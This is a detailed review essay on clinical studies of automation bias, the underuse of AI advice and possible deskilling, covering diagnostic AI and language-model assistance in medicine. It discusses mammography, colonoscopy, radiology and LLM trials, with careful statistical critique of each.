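When participants started with the right diagnosis and then saw a wrong suggestion, they gave up the right diagnosis in 174 of 322 cases (54%). Another 411 decisions were wrong both before and after the wrong suggestion. In a study that looked only at final answers, those errors would be blamed on the AI, even though the participants were already wrong before they saw its suggestion.

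The 54% itself is probably a little too high as a measure of persuasion. People who look twice at a difficult photograph sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. In 44 of 455 cases, or about 10%, participants who had started out wrong moved to the right diagnosis while the AI was pointing somewhere else. A group that saw the photographs twice with no AI would have shown how much of the switching was just indecision, but the study didn't include one. (Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, since most of the advice was right.)

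### Whether experience protects

In both studies, experienced doctors seem to resist wrong advice better. The ear study suggests that a good part of this is simply that they know more to begin with. These are the results for the three photographs with wrong advice.

| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
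| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors ended up with the highest accuracy, but they also lost the most points. Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group, based on a ratio they call automation bias, which divides the number of right answers people abandoned by the number they kept. The whole sample abandoned 174 and kept 148, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, and the researchers treat anything above 1 as a sign that the AI was misleading people. But a ratio of 1 only means that people abandoned as many right answers as they kept. At 0.9, the most experienced doctors still gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with about 58% for students, so experience helped somewhat.

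The senior radiologists' 45.5% is open to the same doubt. They may have been harder to persuade, better at reading those 12 mammograms, or both. There were also only five of them. Among the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment, those with less clinical experience changed their answers more often, but they were no more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a real program that reads a child's medical notes, underlines sentences describing behaviour relevant to autism, links each to an official diagnostic criterion and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one participants, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the program. The researchers had picked eight cases, including two they knew the program got wrong. When the program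 was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%.

Those percentages describe four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Four coin tosses all come up tails one time in 16, so the 0% is much weaker evidence than it looks, even though the interaction between training and the program's correctness was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues also found that they had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying that the child had autism, while the program suggested the opposite. Four of the six participants who saw the program's suggestion made the wrong decision about this child, compared with three of the six who worked without it, so it is hard to attribute many of these errors to the program.

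Trained clinicians were right in 9 of 16 decisions (56%) when the program was right, compared with 15 of 22 (68%) when it was off. Leroy and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have become so sceptical that they ignored good advice. That is possible, but two more correct decisions among the 16 would have closed the gap.

Participants' confidence was little help in detecting errors in either study. In the autism study, it averaged 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2 when the program was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. In the ear study, average confidence on the three photographs with wrong advice was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after participants saw the advice, although their accuracy fell by 16 points.

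### A model with a consistent bias

Studies usually scatter planted errors across unrelated cases, but a real model may repeatedly make the same mistake about the same kind of patient. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such repeated mistakes. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

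The clinicians judged two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with AI predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it.

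| | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

In this study, clinicians without heatmaps were about 14 points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one. Most of that gap was harm, because their accuracy with the biased model was 11 points lower than with no AI. The loss may have been larger for a particular disease, because the accuracy score averages three diagnoses per patient and a bias like the one about age concerns only pneumonia.

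When the biased model predicted pneumonia because of a patient's age, its heatmap highlighted the bones, where low density is a sign of old age, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction, yet some diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour suggests that clinicians first have to understand what such an explanation means, which is hard for someone who has never been taught to read one.

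Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than their data support. The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and a benefit of 7 points would be well worth having. The trial does show that heatmaps of this kind would not have prevented the whole 11-point loss. American regulatory guidance had relied on explanations to help clinicians spot a model's mistakes.

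### Wrong advice from a language model

A wrong mark on an X-ray comes with little or no argument, whereas an LLM can produce several fluent paragraphs supporting a wrong diagnosis. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested the idea directly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors with some training in AI would notice an LLM's errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered.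 For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

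Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the average probably understates how much the errors hurt performance on those cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the second group did an average of about 28 points worse than the first on the other three.

However, the trial had no group of doctors working without the LLM. It shows that doctors do worse with a faulty LLM than with a good one, as expected. If doctors working alone would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations did no harm on average and the unaltered ones helped a lot. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed recommendations did harm and the unaltered ones didn't help. The true figure could easily lie between the two. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every doctor had taken it, but it does show that the course didn't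 fully protect them from the LLM's errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that *any* wrong information misleads doctors. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis would also lower their scores. None of these experiments compared the machine's errors with the same errors from a human source. Goddard's review cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more inclined to trust an automated aid than a human one, so there is some evidence that people defer more to machines. But the medical trials don't establish this, and "automation bias" is a stronger label than most of their results can support.

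The patient is no better off if the doctor would have believed a colleague's mistake too, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because telling doctors to distrust AI is the obvious answer if the problem is a special trust in machines. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that uniform scepticism is the wrong remedy, and the counts from the ear study support them. Participants dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one 174 times, but kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one 746 times. Doctors who trust every suggestion a little less will make fewer of the first mistake and more of the second. It would help more to give them a reason to doubt the particular suggestion that is wrong. Qazi's group has since tried to prompt this selective doubt in a trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

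### From planted errors to real ones

These experiments differ a great deal in how often the advice was wrong and where it came from.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong or biased | Source of the advice | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, prescribing | 30% | Simulated program | Yes |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* | Half the scenarios with software on | Simulated alerts | Yes |
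| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 30%, after ten right suggestions | Invented by the researchers | No |
| Hedman and colleagues, eardrums | 14% | Invented by the researchers | Yes |
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | 50% | Models, some biased on purpose | Yes |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism | 24% of decisions made with the program | Real program, cases chosen for its errors | Yes |
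| Qazi and colleagues, six written cases | 50% in one group | ChatGPT-4o with inserted errors | No |

Researchers plant so many errors because they can't learn much from only a few. If a tool is wrong in one case out of 50, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms for an experiment will see only one error. But a high error rate also inflates any result averaged over all cases. Suppose flawed LLM advice lowers doctors' scores by 28 points on each affected case. With errors in half the cases, the average drop would be 14 points, as in the trial. With errors in one case out of 20, it would be 1.4 points.

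Frequent errors can also bias these experiments the other way, because they keep people alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier research in which highly accurate automation made this kind of error more common, and people were even less likely to notice when it failed. A real tool might therefore mislead doctors less often than these experimental ones, but be more likely to mislead them each time it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues partly allowed for this by starting with ten correct suggestions, though ten mammograms are a poor substitute for a year of reliable use. None of the seven experiments varied the error rate to measure its effect on reliance.

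Another problem with invented advice is that the researchers choose the "AI's" mistakes. In the ear study, they happened to attach wrong suggestions to photographs that people found hard anyway, and Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated automation bias. A real program might also fail on hard photographs, or it might fail on easy ones, perhaps because of glare or earwax, and doctors would then overrule it without much thought. An estimate from invented errors applies to a real tool only if the tool's errors are about as difficult to spot, and checking that requires collecting the real errors first.

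Participants also had less information than they would in a clinic. A GP who suspects fluid behind an eardrum can test how well it moves, which a still photograph doesn't allow, and can ask the parents another question or see the child again in two days. People with fewer ways to check will rely more on the advice they're given. But a GP with a full waiting room may not use those extra checks, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The researchers decline to infer any real-world rate from the prescribing experiment, because the rate will depend on the users, the task and the accuracy of the software.

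## When following AI advice helps on balance

A program that sometimes misleads clinicians can still be worth using if it corrects more of their errors than it causes. Three numbers determine whether it does: *a*, the share of cases in which the AI is right; *r1*, the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right; and *r0*, the clinician's accuracy when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy with the AI is the average of r1 and r0, weighted by how often each situation arises:

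assisted accuracy = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r0

Suppose some dermatologists correctly judge whether a mole is cancerous 80% of the time without help. They then start using a program that is right 90% of the time. They are right in 95% of cases when the program is right, and in 45% when it is wrong. (All these numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 moles, they correctly judge 855 of the 900 with correct advice and 45 of the 100 with wrong advice, so their accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

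The formula also gives the break-even point, where assisted accuracy equals the unaided 80%:

a = (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.70

A program that is right less than 70% of the time would make these dermatologists less accurate if they responded to right and wrong advice as before. If they resisted wrong advice better, and got 60% of those cases right, the break-even point would fall to 57%. Both break-even points are below the dermatologists' own accuracy of 80%, so a program can help people who are more accurate than it is. For that to happen, the program has to be right about some of the cases they get wrong, and they have to recognise when it is.

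The formula gives all errors equal weight, which makes it misleading for screening. If 8 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a program that never flags anyone is right 99.2% of the time. The calculation should therefore be done separately for patients with and without the disease.

### When the AI fails on hard cases

The dermatologists' 80% accuracy is an average over all moles, but the harm from wrong advice depends on how accurate they would have been alone on the 100 moles the program gets wrong. If those moles are no harder than the rest, the dermatologists would have judged 80 of them correctly, and the wrong advice causes 35 additional errors. If the program fails mostly on moles that confuse everyone, they might have judged only 50 correctly, and the wrong advice causes 5 additional errors.

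Overall accuracy still rises from 80% to 90% in both situations, but they need different remedies. Protecting the dermatologists completely from wrong advice would gain them another 35 right answers in the first situation and only 5 in the second. The break-even figure is only a rough guide, because a less accurate program would probably also fail on easier moles, where dermatologists can spot its mistakes more easily.

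*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts from seven clinical studies that can be used in the formula. In one study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips, then saw a real program's answer and decided again.

| | Decisions | Right before seeing the AI | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 7,715 | 86% | 95% |
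| AI wrong | 2,865 | 52% | 42% |
| All | 10,580 | 77% | 80% |

The program was right in 73% of decisions, so it was less accurate than the endoscopists, but it still helped them. They gained 654 right answers where it was right and lost 295 where it was wrong. As with the eardrum photographs, the AI's mistakes tended to fall on cases that people found hard anyway, so wrong advice cost the endoscopists only about 10 points. (Some of the changes may simply come from taking a second look.)

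The loss can be much larger. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Ten readers is a small group, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

### Trials in breast screening and colonoscopy

A randomised trial directly compares the results of care with and without AI, so the formula is unnecessary. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the largest such trial in this field. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists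 read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose images are harder to read, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

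The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial shows that AI support was not materially worse on this outcome. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

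In the MASAI trial, with about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported screening found roughly 74 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening round. Finding them early may have spared some women harsher treatment, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Successful early detection would find cancers like these, but slow-growing, harmless cancers can look the same. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it can't settle whether finding the extra cancers did more good than harm.

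In colonoscopy, researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can become cancer). Sánchez reviews a trial by Repici and colleagues in which 685 patients had a colonoscopy with or without detection software. The software raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in growths smaller than 10 mm, which are less likely to be dangerous than larger ones.

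Later trials have generally found smaller gains. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials in which software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients, found relative increases of 15% to 26% for the three systems with the best evidence.

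Software should help less where doctors already find most adenomas, and Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*. Among their 1,356 participants, the software did no worse than standard colonoscopy, and detection rose significantly only in one exploratory subgroup. The extra lesions found there were mostly tiny and led to more intensive follow-up. But high unaided detection can't fully explain disappointing results. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the detection rate was 38.4% with software and 37.7% without, even though the unaided rate was lower than in Repici's trial.

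Sánchez suggests that AI helps in these tasks because it points to a spot that the clinician can easily inspect. In the formula, easy checking keeps r1 high and prevents r0 from falling too far. A whole diagnosis takes more work to check, so clinicians may reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

### Good advice that goes unused

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group had written an answer scored the reasoning on much the same points as in Qazi's trial.

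Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92%.

Some of the physicians probably ignored good advice, which would have lowered r1. GPT-4 may also have given them worse answers, because they wrote their own prompts, whereas the researchers had refined theirs over several rounds. In that case, *a* was lower for the physicians than the 92% suggests. Goh and colleagues did not measure which explanation was right. The scoring may have favoured GPT-4 too, because missing answers earned no points and a physician short of time is more likely to leave something out.

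Studies that record an answer before and after the advice show underuse more directly. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published. The advice came from a real program in the spinal X-ray and bowel-lesion studies and was simulated in the others.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Dropped a right answer for wrong advice |
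|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

Clinicians were more accurate with AI than alone in all seven studies. But in the four studies where the AI was clearly better than the clinicians, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest this was because clinicians rejected too many of the AI's corrections. They accepted only 16% to 41% of its corrections when they were wrong, and kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the shortfall a "dominance trap" and suggest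 that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but in these studies clinicians were still resisting its errors.

### How radiologists weigh an AI estimate

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied underuse in more detail by asking 227 radiologists for probabilities. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients, with or without the AI's estimate and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was published in 2019 and trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, which is a sensible standard but doesn't establish for certain what each patient had.

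The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimate moved the radiologists towards it but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The AI improved their accuracy when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, but reduced it when its estimate was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine their own opinion with the AI's. It works with log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that lets separate pieces of evidence be added together:

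final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

The low weight means that radiologists underused the AI. For example, suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 50% likely, and the AI then gives a result nine times as common in patients with the abnormality as in those without. A weight of 1 would raise her estimate to 90%, but a weight of 0.26 raises it to only 64%.

A weight of 1 would be right only if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, and it usually isn't, because both come from the same X-ray. The radiologists' second mistake was to ignore this overlap. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. If the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives shadows like it 80% when they are real, she should lower her estimate, even though 30% is above the average.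 In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's was in this middle range.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its estimate. If the radiologists reasoned correctly, many more cases would be best handled by a radiologist using the AI.

The main analysis covers only two broad kinds of abnormality. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same experiment to examine 15 findings, and accuracy rose slightly, from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more. Among those with similar accuracy, the ones whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. This makes sense because a radiologist who is equally sure of all her answers has little basis for deciding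 which ones to give up.

Underuse may also fade with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) in routine care. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone can't show whether they learned to accept good advice or stopped checking. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is a crude measure of whether individual scans were read correctly.

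### Language models since GPT-4

The most recent pooled evidence on LLMs suggests a small average benefit. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel) reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies published up to June 2025, with 498 physicians in total. LLM assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one.

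Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, applied narrower criteria and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.88 percentage points, but that figure comes from just two studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a similar new study might fall, runs from −32 to +41 points. With so few studies, the pooled result is very weak evidence of what a particular hospital should expect. Clinicians with an LLM also did not always outperform the LLM alone.

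The individual trials differ too much for a single average to mean much. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial with 92 physicians, run from November 2023 to April 2024, that tested whether GPT-4 helped them decide how to manage a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, though physicians using it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

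Gains can be large when people know little about the subject. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. But MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that in a test on rheumatology cases, Prof. Valmed, an LLM certified for medical use in the European Union, made diagnosis faster but not more accurate.

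A newer model produced some of the biggest gains among qualified doctors. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then reconsidered them after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The newer model doesn't explain the whole difference from Goh's trial, because the diseases were rare, which gave the doctors more to gain, and everyone received the model's suggestions without having to write a prompt. The study also had no group that reconsidered the cases without AI.

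### What stronger models change

Most of the evidence on LLMs comes from models that are well out of date, including GPT-4. A stronger model raises *a*, which gives more weight to the cases where advice helps. If the program in the dermatology example became 98% accurate and the dermatologists responded as before, their accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%. But the program alone would now be more accurate than the dermatologists using it. Out of 1,000 moles, they would correct 9 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrule it 49 times.

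With these values of r1 and r0, the dermatologists and the program together are more accurate than either alone only if the program's accuracy is between 70% and 90%. Below that range, the dermatologists should ignore the program, and above it, their review lowers accuracy. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics similarly warns that, in medicine generally, doctors who oversee AI might make care worse.

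*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* explains that a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not limited to medicine, found that people with AI usually outperformed people without it. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises the same meta-analysis as showing that collaboration "made things worse" when the model was better than the humans, but this means worse than the model alone.

Clinicians' responses probably won't stay fixed either. If a model is nearly always right, doctors have good reason to follow it more often, which raises r1 and lowers r0. Suppose the dermatologists' accuracy becomes 99% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. Their overall accuracy with the 98% program rises to about 97%, but they now catch only 4 of its 20 errors in every 1,000 moles. (The same habit would be more costly if the program's accuracy later fell.)

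The errors that remain may also be the hardest to catch. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The upgrade mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found.

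High scores for an AI working alone can also overstate how well it would do without a doctor. In Goh's trial, clinicians had examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them up before the cases went to GPT-4. On a ward, somebody still has to notice that the patient is confused, or ask about a medicine missing from the record, before a model can use that information.

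## Whether clinicians lose skill after long use

Long use of AI might also change how well clinicians work without it. An endoscopist who has used polyp-detection software for three years could find fewer polyps when it is off because she has lost some of her ability to spot a flat, pale growth against the bowel wall. Or she could still have that ability but search less carefully because she is used to the software's help. Both are deskilling, because using the AI has made her unaided performance worse. A doctor who trained with the software from her first week may never have acquired the skill, which is a different problem from deskilling.

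Lost ability and lost effort should look different over time. Effort can drop within weeks and recover as soon as a doctor decides to concentrate. Ability should decline slowly, stay reduced even when she tries her hardest on a test, and return only with practice. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure doctors' unaided performance repeatedly, during long use and for months after removing the tool, and record where and how long they looked. To find out whether trainees fail to learn, researchers would have to teach some with AI and some without, then test everyone without it.

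The clearest example of lost ability comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. By comparison, the longest of the three colonoscopy studies below ran for less than four years.

### The Polish study

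Most of the debate in medicine goes back to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres installed polyp-detection software in November and December 2021 for a trial that used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists studied had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

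The researchers looked back at 1,443 diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months or so before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the software. Without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a change of −6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6).

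A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of anything else that changed that winter, including the patients. Budzyń and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to adjust for the patient's sex, age (60 or older) and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The model also allowed for some endoscopists finding more adenomas than others. The odds of finding an adenoma were still lower after the software arrived, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), compared with 0.70 without adjustment. The adjustment made little difference partly because the later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more often male, which should raise it.

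Adjustment can only account for recorded differences. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The number of procedures in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. These patients may have had less worrying complaints and fewer adenomas. The researchers didn't know the reason for referral for 35% of patients before the change and 40% after it, so they could hardly correct for this.

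The lower detection rate could also reflect which patients had their colonoscopy without AI. The trial assigned people to AI or standard colonoscopy by date, but it was designed for screening, and diagnostic patients got whichever setting applied on the day they came. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the article doesn't make clear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomised. If staff booked the patients most likely to have polyps on days when the software was on, the detection rate on the other days would fall without any change in the doctors.

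The results for patients examined with AI also make the study harder to interpret. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked unaided before the software arrived, although that difference could be chance. The doctors may have become so much less skilled or careful that the software couldn't make up for it. Or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, in which case the software would have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 13%. That is well below the gain of about 21% in the 2024 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, but with so few patients, chance could explain the gap. The study can't rule out either explanation, and both could be partly true.

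The fall also varied widely between centres. The later counts in this table are the totals minus the published earlier counts.

| Centre | Before the software | After, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

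The centres that started highest had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the others had less room to fall, but they also mention regression to the mean, in which a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three even if nothing else changes. Much of the result depends on Centre 3. Without it, the overall fall is 4.5 points, which chance could explain, though it would be unfair to dismiss the problem by leaving out the worst centre.

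If the decline was real, it seems to have mostly affected the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a sizeable change.

Even if the decline is real, three months is very little time for someone with 27 years of experience to lose an ability. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits or been more tired because of the heavier workload. A change of habit is plausible because endoscopists in an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, moved their eyes less when the software was on. Budzyń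 and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the endoscope out, which might have shown whether the doctors in their study also searched less on days without the software.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. That could well happen, but the Polish data show no improvement in exchange. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to this and other letters, call their own work "hypothesis-generating", which is a fair description. News coverage has been less careful. Lenharo's article, for example, presents the study as showing "how quickly AI tools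 can erode human abilities".

### The Japanese study and its critics

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the endoscopy rooms had detection software, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room throughout. The researchers started with 18,962 patients, applied exclusions, and then matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

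The researchers classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived, and as low detectors otherwise. They kept a running tally of each group's successes and failures. The slope of this tally changes when the detection rate changes. In rooms without AI, the high detectors improved over the three years and the low detectors stayed about the same. Regression to the mean would have lowered the high detectors' rates, so it can't explain their improvement.

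An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this the "first robust evidence" that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. "Robust" is too strong a word for an observational study at a single hospital, and the editorial notes that the study included no beginners and that the research team included developers of the software. Doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included none.

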